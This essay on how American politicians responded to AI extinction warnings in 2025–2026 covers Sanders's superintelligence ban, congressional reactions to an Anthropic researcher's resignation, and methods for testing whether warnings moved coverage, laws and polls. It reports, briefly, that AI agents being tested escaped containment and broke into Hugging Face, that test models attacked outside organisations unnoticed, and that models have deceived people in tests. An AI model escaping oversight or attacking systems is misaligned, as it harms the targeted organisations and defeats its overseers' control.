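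In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose prediction had made people chuckle in the White House briefing room in 2023, and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies train an AI system until it behaves well, rather than writing its goals into it line by line, and can't check what goals it has ended up with. A system far more capable than people, with goals even slightly different from theirs, would have reasons to take resources people need and to stop people from interfering. Developers would get only one attempt to get its goals right. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty to stop anyone from training more powerful systems, with international monitoring of large collections of AI chips. The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers.

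On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence. It is nearly as short as the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, but it demands a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed. So did Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

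No government banned anything as a result of the book and the statement, but they moved the demand from a six-month pause to a prohibition and showed that people who agreed on little else would publicly support one. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban eleven months later. His proposal resembled theirs, so a link is plausible, but he gave other reasons for it.

### What happened before September

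Sanders had been worried about AI for a while when he told the Senate on 25 February 2026 that Hinton and other experts saw a real chance of people losing control of it. The speech was printed as *Artificial Intelligence* (Sanders, 2026). He had also met researchers in California. This is a documented link between a warning and a politician, though the warning reached him in conversations rather than an open letter. Most of the speech was about jobs, children and billionaires, and his remedy was a ban on new AI data centres.

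In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes in software. The company gave selected organisations access first so that they could repair their own systems. The model's abilities worried officials who had shown little interest in the risk of human extinction, including those responsible for the banks. The AI security order that Trump signed soon afterwards has officials select models by their cyber capabilities, which were what had made Mythos alarming, so a link is plausible here too. The order responded to a much more ordinary fear than Biden's order had.

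Then, in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Anthropic announced that models it was testing had attacked outside organisations three times, and that it had taken months to notice.

On 10 August, nineteen House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson for immediate hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies (Casar, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026). They called the incidents a possible "canary in the coal mine" and added that AI might put millions of people out of work. They didn't mention Hinton, the open letters or extinction, so their letter gives a rough idea of what effect the incidents could have in Congress by themselves. Only Democrats signed it, and Johnson didn't grant the hearings.

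### September 2026, day by day

On 3 September Sanders announced that he would propose a permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI. He was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. He wrote that if the heads of the AI companies acknowledged they were losing control of their technology, it was irresponsible to let them make it more advanced, and he cited the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI released a new model, Astra, the same day, and the company's president said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

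The best-known warning of the month came five days later, so it can't have prompted Sanders's proposal. The order is easy to confuse because Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who leads the House progressives, didn't present the bill itself until 23 September, when the uproar was well under way.

On 8 September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months and gave up his shares. He wrote on X that AI developers sincerely believed their technology might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded sensible in the press expressed fear in private. Coxon had also worked at OpenAI, and *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) quotes his complaint that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

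People had resigned from AI companies with warnings before, but this time colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed within hours. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He believed the company was trying its best but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its research teams, added that senior employees were generally more worried than junior ones.

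VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, noted that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had issued their own warnings only days earlier. VandeHei and Allen admitted that nobody could verify such vague statements, and reported the critics' view that the companies were inflating their valuations and inviting rules that would suit them. They still thought members of Congress, in particular, needed to know what the people building AI believed.

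By 11 September dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, mostly Democrats but also a handful of Republicans, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. Ted Lieu, who had signed the Statement on AI Risk in 2023, promoted the kill-switch bill he had written with Moran. Moran was more guarded and asked for "deliberate, thoughtful, and prudent policymaking". One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

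OpenAI also saw an opportunity. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the company emailed congressional offices on 9 September to urge them to pass "foundational AI safety legislation". OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier.

The best evidence that Coxon's post influenced legislation concerns a bill whose text the senators hadn't released. Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, was negotiating it with two Republicans, the majority leader, John Thune, and the chairman of the Commerce Committee, Ted Cruz. LaCasse relays a report from people familiar with the talks that Coxon's resignation had largely motivated the bill. Senate aides said in Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) that it built on legislation that Thune and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous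 Congress. The accounts are compatible, since senators may well pick up an old draft when they need a bill quickly. But the claim about Coxon comes from anonymous people who may have wanted the bill to seem urgent.

On 13 September Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, said that lawmakers needed to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Johnson told CNN the same day that Congress shouldn't smother American innovation. Two days later he said the companies could regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the country lose its lead over China.

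Trump went much further. In a post on 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax, likening it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He treated the executives' warnings as grounds for suspicion, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. In another post he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

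Hawley and Blumenthal asked the Senate's leaders for a vote on 15 September. In their letter, quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they argued that "rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public websites had removed any lingering doubt about the danger. They based their case on these incidents, though Coxon's post probably helped them choose the week.

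Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that by 16 September the window for passing a law before the midterm elections was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate to approve by unanimous consent a small bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He considered anything more ambitious impossible before the elections. The same day, 107 House Democrats wrote to Johnson asking him to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards. Stan (2026) reported in *Action, not vacation* that Johnson signalled he would not, and the House was due to leave the next day.

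Nineteen House Democrats signed the August letter, and 107 signed the one in September. Coxon and his colleagues probably caused much of the increase, because so many members responded directly to their posts. But by September OpenAI's leaders had also spoken out, a new model had been released, and the election was five weeks closer. The second letter was also politically convenient for any Democrat to sign, because it accused Republicans of going on holiday.

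On 29 September, three weeks after Coxon's post, Cruz and Klobuchar said their talks were at a standstill. According to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), there would be no committee action before the election, and Cruz said he was frustrated.

### The bills

Congress wasn't short of proposals. The table compares the main ones with the date of Coxon's post.

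| Bill | What it would do | Did it exist before 8 September? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | Have the Energy Department test advanced AI and assess risks including loss of control | Yes, since September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act (Jay Obernolte, Republican, and Lori Trahan, Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks, and preempt state laws on AI development for three years | Yes |
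| Lieu and Moran's kill-switch bill | Require a kill switch in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns | Yes |
| Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz's bill | Text unreleased when the talks stalled | In part, as a bill from the previous Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new department writes safety rules | Announced on 3 September |
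| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist | Apparently not; the plan became public on 29 September |

Nearly all of these proposals were on the way before Coxon resigned. His post gave members a reason to push bills they already had and reporters a reason to ask about them, which is how Kingdon would expect a warning to work. He might have been less impressed by the number of proposals, because supporters of federal action were divided among half a dozen bills and Roll Call found that none had a critical mass of support. The FRONTIER Act was the broadest of the bipartisan bills, but its preemption clause put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

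The Sanders and Casar bill would go much further than anything governments adopted after 2023. It defines superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognition across domains or could destroy humanity. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), a Department of Artificial Intelligence would write the rules, and companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would also work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, according to Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026).

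The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, or to modify the system's own functions. Without this clause, the ban would do nothing until somebody had built a superintelligence. But existing models have already deceived people in tests, so the clause could cover them too. The libertarian magazine Reason complained in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI, which is a plausible reading of the precursor clause, at least.

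Some people who shared Sanders's fears wouldn't support his bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, credited him and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The two men presented the bill during a state visit by the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and Sanders urged Trump to work with Xi on limits. The day before, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that whoever won the race to superintelligence "wins".

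### After the election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. Mesa (2026), in *Democrats' AI Dilemma*, writes that the party relied on scepticism about AI to win. Sanders had wanted this. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he said in September, in Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. But the AI issue that voters could decide directly was data centres, and they passed 46 of 47 measures restricting them, according to Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*. The results don't show how many voters objected to the noise, the electricity bills or the existential risk from AI.

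The winners had been planning a select committee on AI since before the election. Lieu and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, wanted one in the House with the power to subpoena witnesses, and Jeffries was reportedly open to it. Other Democrats resisted because they already sat on committees that deal with AI and didn't want to lose the subject. The anonymous sceptic who thought Coxon was wrong liked the idea because other members' staff wouldn't have to learn about AI. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposed a joint committee of both chambers that would focus on automated AI research.

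That danger was also drawing legislators away from the broader ban. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. Khanna's planned bill has the same target, and Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that it would carry criminal penalties. The narrower ban has a practical advantage because inspectors could examine a company's automated AI research through its staff, computers and records, whereas people may not agree that a system is superintelligent until it is too late to ban it. But AI already writes much of the companies' code, so the narrower ban would also affect their daily work, and legislators would have to decide how much help from AI counts as self-improvement.

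Jeffries's own plans are less clear. Mesa describes an AI program, built by one of his staff, that read Democratic politicians' posts and drafted advice. Its drafts after Coxon resigned recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill", and suggested that Jeffries avoid repeating Coxon's concerns because of Anthropic's donations to Democrats. Jeffries's office said that it hadn't known about the program and had never used its material.

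There will probably be plenty of hearings, though many may concern other matters. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, list the investigations that Democrats have promised for 2027. Besides AI companies, these cover surveillance, data centres, Elon Musk's businesses and the government's ties to the industry. In late November Jeffries promised a wide-ranging investigation of the chip company Nvidia and of the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Committees have limited time, the kind of constraint Hilgartner and Bosk describe, and allegations of corruption against named people are easier to investigate than a forecast.

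Republicans control both chambers until 3 January. At the start of December they scheduled the House Science Committee's *Innovation at Work* (2026), a hearing on how AI is improving American lives.

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was a national emergency. Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, points out that only the president can formally declare one, that no vote followed, and that Sanders's bill hadn't moved since it went to the Commerce Committee in September. Sanders intends to reintroduce it in the new Congress. According to Curi (2026), in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency*, the case he prepared was largely a list of elite warnings from Hinton, Bengio, Musk, Dario Amodei, more than 1,000 scientists, and Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano was a graduate student when he won one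 of the Future of Life Institute's first grants in 2015.

None of the bills in the table had become law by early December. The federal government's main response to the risks of new models was still its unpublished voluntary testing framework. More than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked the government to release it, according to LaCasse, and a non-profit sued to obtain it. Hawley had given OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about Hugging Face.

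### Downs's stages, out of order

Both the alarm and the optimism of Downs's second stage were present in September. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, said that fixing the national debt would take decades and enormous political courage, but that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone wanted it, including the industry.

Downs expected people to realise gradually what they would have to sacrifice to solve a problem, but in 2026 they heard about the sacrifices almost at once. Within a week of Coxon's post, Johnson spoke of losing to China, and Moran was insisting that AI had to flourish. The second and third stages of Downs's cycle happened together, probably because opponents had been making these arguments since 2023. People therefore heard about the sacrifices before the government had acted, and Congress created no agency whose staff and budget could outlast the alarm.

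The fourth stage, decline, is harder to find. The Senate talks stalled within three weeks, but there is little sign that legislators had become discouraged or bored, as Downs would expect. They ran out of sitting days, which Downs didn't allow for, and many Democrats preferred to wait for a majority. Sanders's speech in December and the plans for a select committee suggest that the issue was still on the policy agenda three months after the post.

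His cycle also fits poorly with the longer history, in which the revivals have been getting bigger. Attention to AI risk revived in 2023 and again in 2026, and in Congress, at least, the second revival involved more members and more drastic proposals than the first.

### What was different from 2023

Advocates in 2026 could point to AI systems that had escaped a test and attacked other companies, whereas in 2023 they had only a chatbot and an argument. Even legislators with no interest in extinction could be angry about the attacks. But the incidents were weak focusing events. They resembled Three Mile Island more than the *Exxon Valdez*, because a break-in at a company most voters have never heard of leaves nothing to photograph.

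The people giving the warnings had also changed. The most prominent signatories in 2023 were company heads and eminent professors, while the people who caused the uproar in 2026 were employees. One of them had just given up his shares, which made their posts harder to dismiss as publicity, though Trump still dismissed them. Unlike those behind the pause letter, the employees became famous without being known for a particular proposal, so lawmakers could attach the warning to whatever bill they had.

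The change of president probably mattered most. The US measures that followed the warnings of 2023 were voluntary commitments, an institute and an executive order, none of which needed a vote in Congress. Sunak didn't need a vote in Parliament for his institute either. A sympathetic president or prime minister could act on a warning within months. In 2026 the president was hostile, so the warnings went to Congress, which had passed no law on frontier AI even in 2023, when the president was sympathetic.

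It is still early, however. Less than thirteen weeks separate Coxon's post from Sanders's speech, and someone judging the 2023 wave at the same point might have called it a failure in America. In late June 2023, thirteen weeks after the pause letter made headlines, Britain had announced a summit and chosen a chairman for its taskforce, but the US government had adopted nothing. The companies made their promises a month later, and Biden issued his order four months later.

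The election gave Democrats a reason to talk about AI and promise action, but it also took the House out of Washington nine days after Coxon's post. It made delay attractive too, because a party that expects to win can write a stronger bill later and blame its opponents in the meantime. Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, told Solender that AI should be a top priority in the next Congress and that Republicans should be ashamed of having done nothing.

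The Democrats' victory removes only some of the obstacles. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republicans such as Hawley, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. He has also given his party a simple position on extinction, which it didn't have in 2023. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, rejected the word "hoax" in September, but even he wanted the industry to regulate itself first, and he is retiring.

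## Did news coverage and legislative activity follow the warnings?

If the warnings influenced more than a few politicians, the effect should show up in counts of news articles, hearings and laws. All three counts have risen a great deal since 2014, but so has almost everything else to do with AI, and most of the counts cover AI as a whole rather than the danger the warnings were about.

### What newspapers printed

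The longest series covers The New York Times from 1986 to 2016 and comes from *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), by the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz. Discussion of AI rose sharply from 2009, five years before Hawking and his colleagues wrote in The Independent, so the warnings can't have started the rise. Coverage was more optimistic than pessimistic throughout. Worry about losing control of AI became more common in the later years, which might reflect the first wave of warnings. But worries about jobs and ethics also grew, as did hopes for AI in medicine and education, so reporters may have been writing more about every aspect of a technology that had started to work.

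For the ChatGPT period, the Swedish study of 74 newspaper opinion pieces separates long-term risk, which includes extinction, from short-term risk. Bruinsma and colleagues classed 11 pieces as mainly about long-term risk and 31 as mainly about short-term risk, while the other 32 didn't make risk a central argument. Both kinds of warning became more frequent after ChatGPT came out, but short-term ones increased more. No politicians or computer scientists wrote any of the 11 pieces on long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of them, and in a sample this small, a single frequent writer can create the appearance of a national trend.

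One of the 11, which accused AI companies of playing Russian roulette, appeared on 18 February 2023, more than five weeks before the pause letter made headlines, so the letter evidently didn't prompt it. Bruinsma and colleagues also cite a study of English-language news in which coverage of generative AI rose sharply around the time of technical breakthroughs and policy debates.

In a much larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to identify and categorize the harms each article reported. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, about half mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, a third mentioned legal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy,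 and 7.24 percent mentioned existential risk.

That is about 1,180 articles, or less than 3 percent of the 42,853 AI articles the team downloaded. It seems a small share for a period that included the pause letter, the Statement on AI Risk and the Bletchley summit. The figure is rough because the team could use only articles that were free to read, and GPT-4o often disagreed with the human coders about categories, although it was better at recognising existential risk than most other categories. The published shares cover the whole 34 months, so they can't show whether the subject became more common after a warning.

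Existential risk came up in 9.0 percent of the European articles and 6.7 percent of the North American ones. Across all countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned it more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 percent against 6.8 percent), which is surprising given that Trump later dismissed the danger as a hoax.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), by the same three researchers, compares six countries over the same period but uses a different list of risks. It places extinction in a broad category for unsafe, faulty and limited AI systems, which 20.0 percent of the American articles touched on. Treating that category as existential risk would make the subject seem nearly three times as common as in the other study. The category also covers quite different complaints. In the paper's examples from American outlets, left-leaning outlets focused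 on chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control.

### Witnesses and laws

Political activity rose more abruptly. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index, reports 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025, with a growing share from industry. The 2017 figure supports the view that the first wave of warnings had little effect on Congress, since by then famous people had been warning about AI for three years.

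The sevenfold jump in 2023 is harder to interpret. Stanford HAI connects it with the arrival of generative AI tools, but it is equally consistent with an effect from the open letters. The subjects of the hearings don't show which explanation is right, because none of the twelve subject headings is about catastrophe or loss of control. Between 2017 and 2025, 113 witnesses spoke at hearings on AI governance in general and 74 at hearings on national security and defence. Sam Altman's testimony of May 2023 presumably belongs under general governance, along with testimony from people who never mentioned extinction. The count probably leaves out the Senate's session on "doomsday scenarios" because it was a forum, not a hearing.

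State legislatures passed fewer than 10 AI laws in 2020 and 150 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2025), the total was 49 in 2023 and 131 in 2024, so the steepest rise came the year after the pause letter. A delay of about a year would be natural, because legislators need time to draft bills and many legislatures meet for only part of the year. But 2024 was also a presidential election year, which gave 15 more states an obvious reason to take up rules on election deepfakes. Only five states had such rules before.

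States passed new AI laws slightly more slowly in 2026. Brennen counted 109 by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states that had passed any fell from 39 to 29. He thinks federal pressure may have discouraged some states.

### Why the trackers disagree

Organisations that track state AI laws disagree on how many passed in 2025. They include Stanford HAI, Brennen's centre at New York University, the legislative tracking firm MultiState (*2025 State of State AI Policy*), the advocacy group Transparency Coalition (2025), and the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (*The State of State AI 2025*, 2025).

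| Tracker | What it counts | State laws in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Brennen's centre | AI laws, with data-centre laws listed separately | 159, plus 37 on data centres |
| Stanford HAI | Laws whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence" | 150 |
| MultiState | Laws related to AI, broadly defined | 144 |
| Transparency Coalition | Laws from a list of nearly 600 AI bills | 73 by late October |
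| Future of Privacy Forum | Laws from a list of 210 bills that affect industry | About 9 percent of the list, or roughly 19 |

The trackers start with different lists of bills and serve different readers. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) explains that its list combines the interests of many clients, who follow bills for different reasons. *US state AI legislation reviewing the 2025 session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, covers only bills that apply across many sectors, so it leaves out rules for hiring software or government agencies.

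Two trackers can also reach similar totals by counting different laws. A search for the phrase "artificial intelligence" will catch a law that mentions AI once in passing and miss a deepfake law that uses other words. So the similarity between Stanford HAI's count of 150 and MultiState's 144 is weak evidence that they counted the same laws.

The bigger difficulty in linking these laws to extinction warnings is that many of them cover other subjects. MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law* (2025) reported, before the year was over, that governors had signed 68 bills on deepfakes, nearly half of the firm's final total of AI laws for the year. Future of Privacy Forum found that most of the laws on its much shorter list dealt with state investment or the government's own use of AI.

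Only two of the 2025 laws, California's and New York's, were comprehensive laws on frontier models. If the warnings had doubled that number, Stanford HAI's total would have risen from 150 to 152, a change far smaller than the differences between trackers' counts.

Totals also combine measures that restrict AI with measures that limit such restrictions. In April 2025 Montana created a "right to compute", which limits the state's power to restrict AI. Stanford HAI discusses it alongside laws that impose new duties on companies. Stanford HAI also counted 25 federal AI regulations in 2023, 59 in 2024 and 58 in 2025. The total barely changed in 2025, although it included Trump's order replacing Biden's policy and his order against state AI laws. Someone using the totals to measure the lasting influence of the 2023 warnings would count these orders as evidence of that influence, even though they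 reversed it.

### Five million tweets

The study by Schiff comes closer to showing who influences whom, because he compared three groups week by week and looked at what they were saying about AI. He did it in five steps:

1. He collected about 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles, all from 2017 to 2019.
2. He used lists of keywords to find three frames. Words like "growth" and "invest" marked innovation, "China" and "arms race" marked competition, and "bias", "privacy" and "safe" marked ethics. A tweet could belong to more than one frame.
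3. He added up the tweets and articles for each week.
4. He compared the groups in pairs, asking whether Congress tweeted more about AI in weeks when the public did. This was a regression with an ARIMA model for the errors, which allows for the fact that one week's count tends to resemble the last.
5. He put all three groups into a vector autoregression (VAR). It predicts each group's activity from its own activity and that of the other two over the previous couple of weeks.

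The main finding, from the fourth step, is what happened in Congress when public tweeting rose by one standard deviation, roughly the amount by which a typical week differs from the average.

| Frame | Extra congressional tweets that week | Weekly average | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 1.49 | 6.66 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 0.46 | 2.28 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 0.26 | 1.98 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
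| Competition | 0.03 | 0.81 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of finding a link at least this strong by chance if no link existed. Researchers usually want it below 0.05. The links for AI in general and for innovation meet that threshold, but the link for ethics doesn't. That result doesn't rule out public influence on ethics, because the estimated increase is 13 percent, which would be hard to confirm with only about two such tweets a week from all of Congress.

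Whether the public led Congress is less certain. A one-standard-deviation rise in congressional tweets was associated with only 2.4 percent more public tweets, and Schiff infers from this asymmetry that influence ran mostly from the public to Congress. But the link from Congress to the public was statistically no weaker than the reverse (p = 0.002). The percentages differ at least partly because a count of six or seven congressional tweets varies more, relative to its average, than a count of 31,000 public ones.

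The VAR model supports Schiff's argument better. In it, public tweeting accounted for about 9 to 10 percent of the variation in Congress's tweets about AI, while Congress's tweets accounted for almost none of the variation in the public's. However, the effect was no longer statistically significant when Schiff excluded same-week tweets and used only public tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier. If the public did lead, Congress followed within days. Schiff acknowledges that both could also have been reacting to the same news.

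None of this directly tests the effect of elite warnings, because the models have no variable for them. The "public" is anyone who used the hashtag #AI, from students to professors. The study period is also poorly suited to the question, since it began as the first wave of warnings was ending and ended three years before ChatGPT was released.

There is also no frame for extinction. The ethics keywords include "fear", "threat" and "humanity", but also "privacy", "diversity" and "environmental". A tweet about safe self-driving cars would count in the same way as a tweet about human extinction. Tweeting about AI is also not the same as writing a law about it.

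One of Schiff's descriptive results may be more relevant to the warnings than the models are. Over the three years, the share of Congress's AI tweets that used the ethics frame rose from almost none to about half, while the share among the public rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent. Members of Congress must therefore have gotten their interest in AI ethics mostly from somewhere other than the public. Researchers and campaigners who studied bias are good candidates, given what they published in those years. Experts can therefore probably change how Congress discusses AI without a public outcry, though this case concerned ethics rather than extinction.

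### How to test a warning

A direct test has to include the date of the warning in the model. The standard method is interrupted time series analysis, which extends the trend from before an event and measures how far later figures depart from it.

Suppose a researcher counts the newspaper articles each month that mention both AI and human extinction. The formula would be:

articles = a + b × t + c × D + d × D × (t − T) + error

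Here t is the number of the month, and T is the first month after the warning. D is 0 before T and 1 from then on. The data determine the other four numbers: a is the starting level, b is monthly growth before the warning, c is the immediate jump, and d is the change in monthly growth afterwards.

Take some invented figures. Coverage starts from a level of 20 articles and grows by 2 a month. A warning at the start of month 13 adds 60 articles at once (c = 60), and the effect then shrinks by 5 a month (d = −5). Leaving out the error, the series would look like this:

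| Month | Expected without the warning | Counted | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44 | 44 | 0 |
| 13 | 46 | 106 | 60 |
| 19 | 58 | 88 | 30 |
| 25 | 70 | 70 | 0 |

By month 25 the warning no longer has any effect, as Downs would expect, but newspapers still print 26 more articles a month than they did just before it. Anyone who compared only those two months would credit the warning with growth that would have happened without it. Most claims that the open letters "started the conversation" rely on this kind of comparison.

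The model's error term has to allow for the possibility that busy months cluster, as Schiff's did for busy weeks. Otherwise, the researcher will be too confident in the result.

### The letter and GPT-4

The method can't separate the effect of a warning from the effects of other events that happen at the same time. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and the pause letter made headlines on 29 March, so the formula needs a separate on/off variable for each.

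In monthly data, the variables for GPT-4 and the letter both change from 0 to 1 in March 2023 and stay there. Because the two columns are identical, the model can estimate only their combined effect. If coverage rose by 60 articles, GPT-4 might account for all 60, or GPT-4 and the letter might account for 30 each. GPT-4 could even have added 80 while the letter made editors less interested in the subject and reduced coverage by 20. More months of data wouldn't help, because the two columns would still be identical.

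The researcher could instead code the letter as starting in April, since it was in the news for only three days in March. The columns would then differ only in March, so the whole estimate would depend on whatever else was in the news that month.

Daily data are much better for separating the effect of GPT-4 from that of the letter, because from 14 to 28 March the model was out but the letter was not yet public. Suppose that newspapers printed 4 articles a day mentioning extinction before GPT-4, 7 a day during those 15 days, and 25 a day in the week after the letter appeared. A researcher could then attribute the first increase, of 3 a day, to the model and most of the second, of 18 a day, to the letter.

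Many of those 18 would be reports of the letter itself, which show only that newspapers covered it. Excluding them would better show whether reporters went on mentioning extinction in other stories about AI. The count would have to stop before the news of Hinton's departure from Google, which was in the papers by 1 May, because after that it would be hard to tell which warning was responsible.

No data can show what the letter would have achieved without GPT-4. Its signatories wanted to stop the training of anything more powerful than GPT-4, so there would have been no such letter without that model. A daily series can show only what the letter added after the model's release.

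The Statement on AI Risk should be easier to study because none of the leading laboratories released a major model in the week it appeared, although Altman had testified to the Senate only two weeks before. Coxon's resignation in September 2026 is a harder case, because OpenAI had released Astra five days earlier. Monthly data would combine the resignation with the Astra release, just as they combine the pause letter with GPT-4.

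Another approach is to compare coverage of extinction with coverage of other AI risks. ChatGPT gave reporters reasons to write about cheating, jobs and privacy as well as extinction. If articles about extinction rose faster than the others from 29 March onwards, the letter would be the most likely explanation. Allaham and colleagues already have most of the data needed, since they collected their articles by date and sorted them by risk. But their 1,180 articles on existential risk average only about 35 a month across 27 countries, so a daily comparison would need a larger collection.

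### Comparing countries

Comparing countries could also help if a warning had more force in some than in others. Sweden is a promising case because Max Tegmark, who initiated the pause letter, is Swedish, and Bruinsma and colleagues note that the country's media sometimes consult him as an expert. They suggest Norway and Denmark for follow-up studies. People there could also use ChatGPT, but their editors had no compatriot behind the letter.

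Suppose that monthly articles on extinction rose from 5 to 25 in Sweden and from 5 to 15 in Denmark. The Danish increase of 10 would be the estimated effect of ChatGPT and international news in each country, and the remaining increase of 10 in Sweden would be the estimated extra effect of the letter there. This calculation, known as difference-in-differences, assumes that coverage would have grown by the same amount in both countries without the letter. It would probably understate the letter's total effect, because Danish newspapers could report it too and the calculation would miss any effect it had there.

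In Italy, it would be hard to separate the letter's effect on news coverage from that of the ChatGPT ban. The country's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT just after the letter appeared, and the ban was itself a big story about AI. Otherwise Italy might be an even better experiment, because Italians could read about the warning after losing easy access to the product.

These methods work best for things that happen every day, such as articles, tweets and speeches in parliament, and much less well for laws. Most state legislatures had finished for the year by July 2026, so the warnings of that September could lead to few new state laws before 2027, however persuasive they were. There are also very few laws on frontier models. With three states to study, a researcher would learn more from reading successive drafts of the bills and interviewing the people who wrote them.

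## Do warnings change what the public believes and wants?

Legislators have a reason to follow subjects that voters care about, and Schiff found some sign of this in tweets about AI by members of Congress. A warning could therefore influence legislators through public opinion as well as directly. To influence them through public opinion, it would have to change how worried people are about a catastrophe, whether they want AI regulated, or how important they think AI is compared with other issues. Poll results differ across these three measures.

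Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run polling on AI is rare because most surveys measure opinion only once. The few pollsters who have repeated a question word for word are therefore the most useful here.

### Worry about catastrophe

In April 2015, three months after the first open letter, Monmouth University asked Americans whether they worried that machines with artificial intelligence could one day threaten the existence of the human race. About 44 percent were very or somewhat worried, and 55 percent were when Monmouth asked again in January 2023. The pause letter can't have caused the rise, because it didn't appear until that March. ChatGPT, released two months before the second poll, might have, but two polls eight years apart can't show when opinion changed. The 2015 figure suggests that most Americans weren't worried even when Hawking's and Musk's warnings were recent.

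The best series since then comes from the polling company YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

| Date of poll | Very or somewhat concerned | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | Five days after the pause letter made headlines |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | Just after the Bletchley summit |
| November to December 2024 | 36% | Two months after the veto of SB 1047 |
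| March 2025 | 37% | A month after the Paris summit |
| June 2025 | 43% | Before the book and the Statement on Superintelligence |

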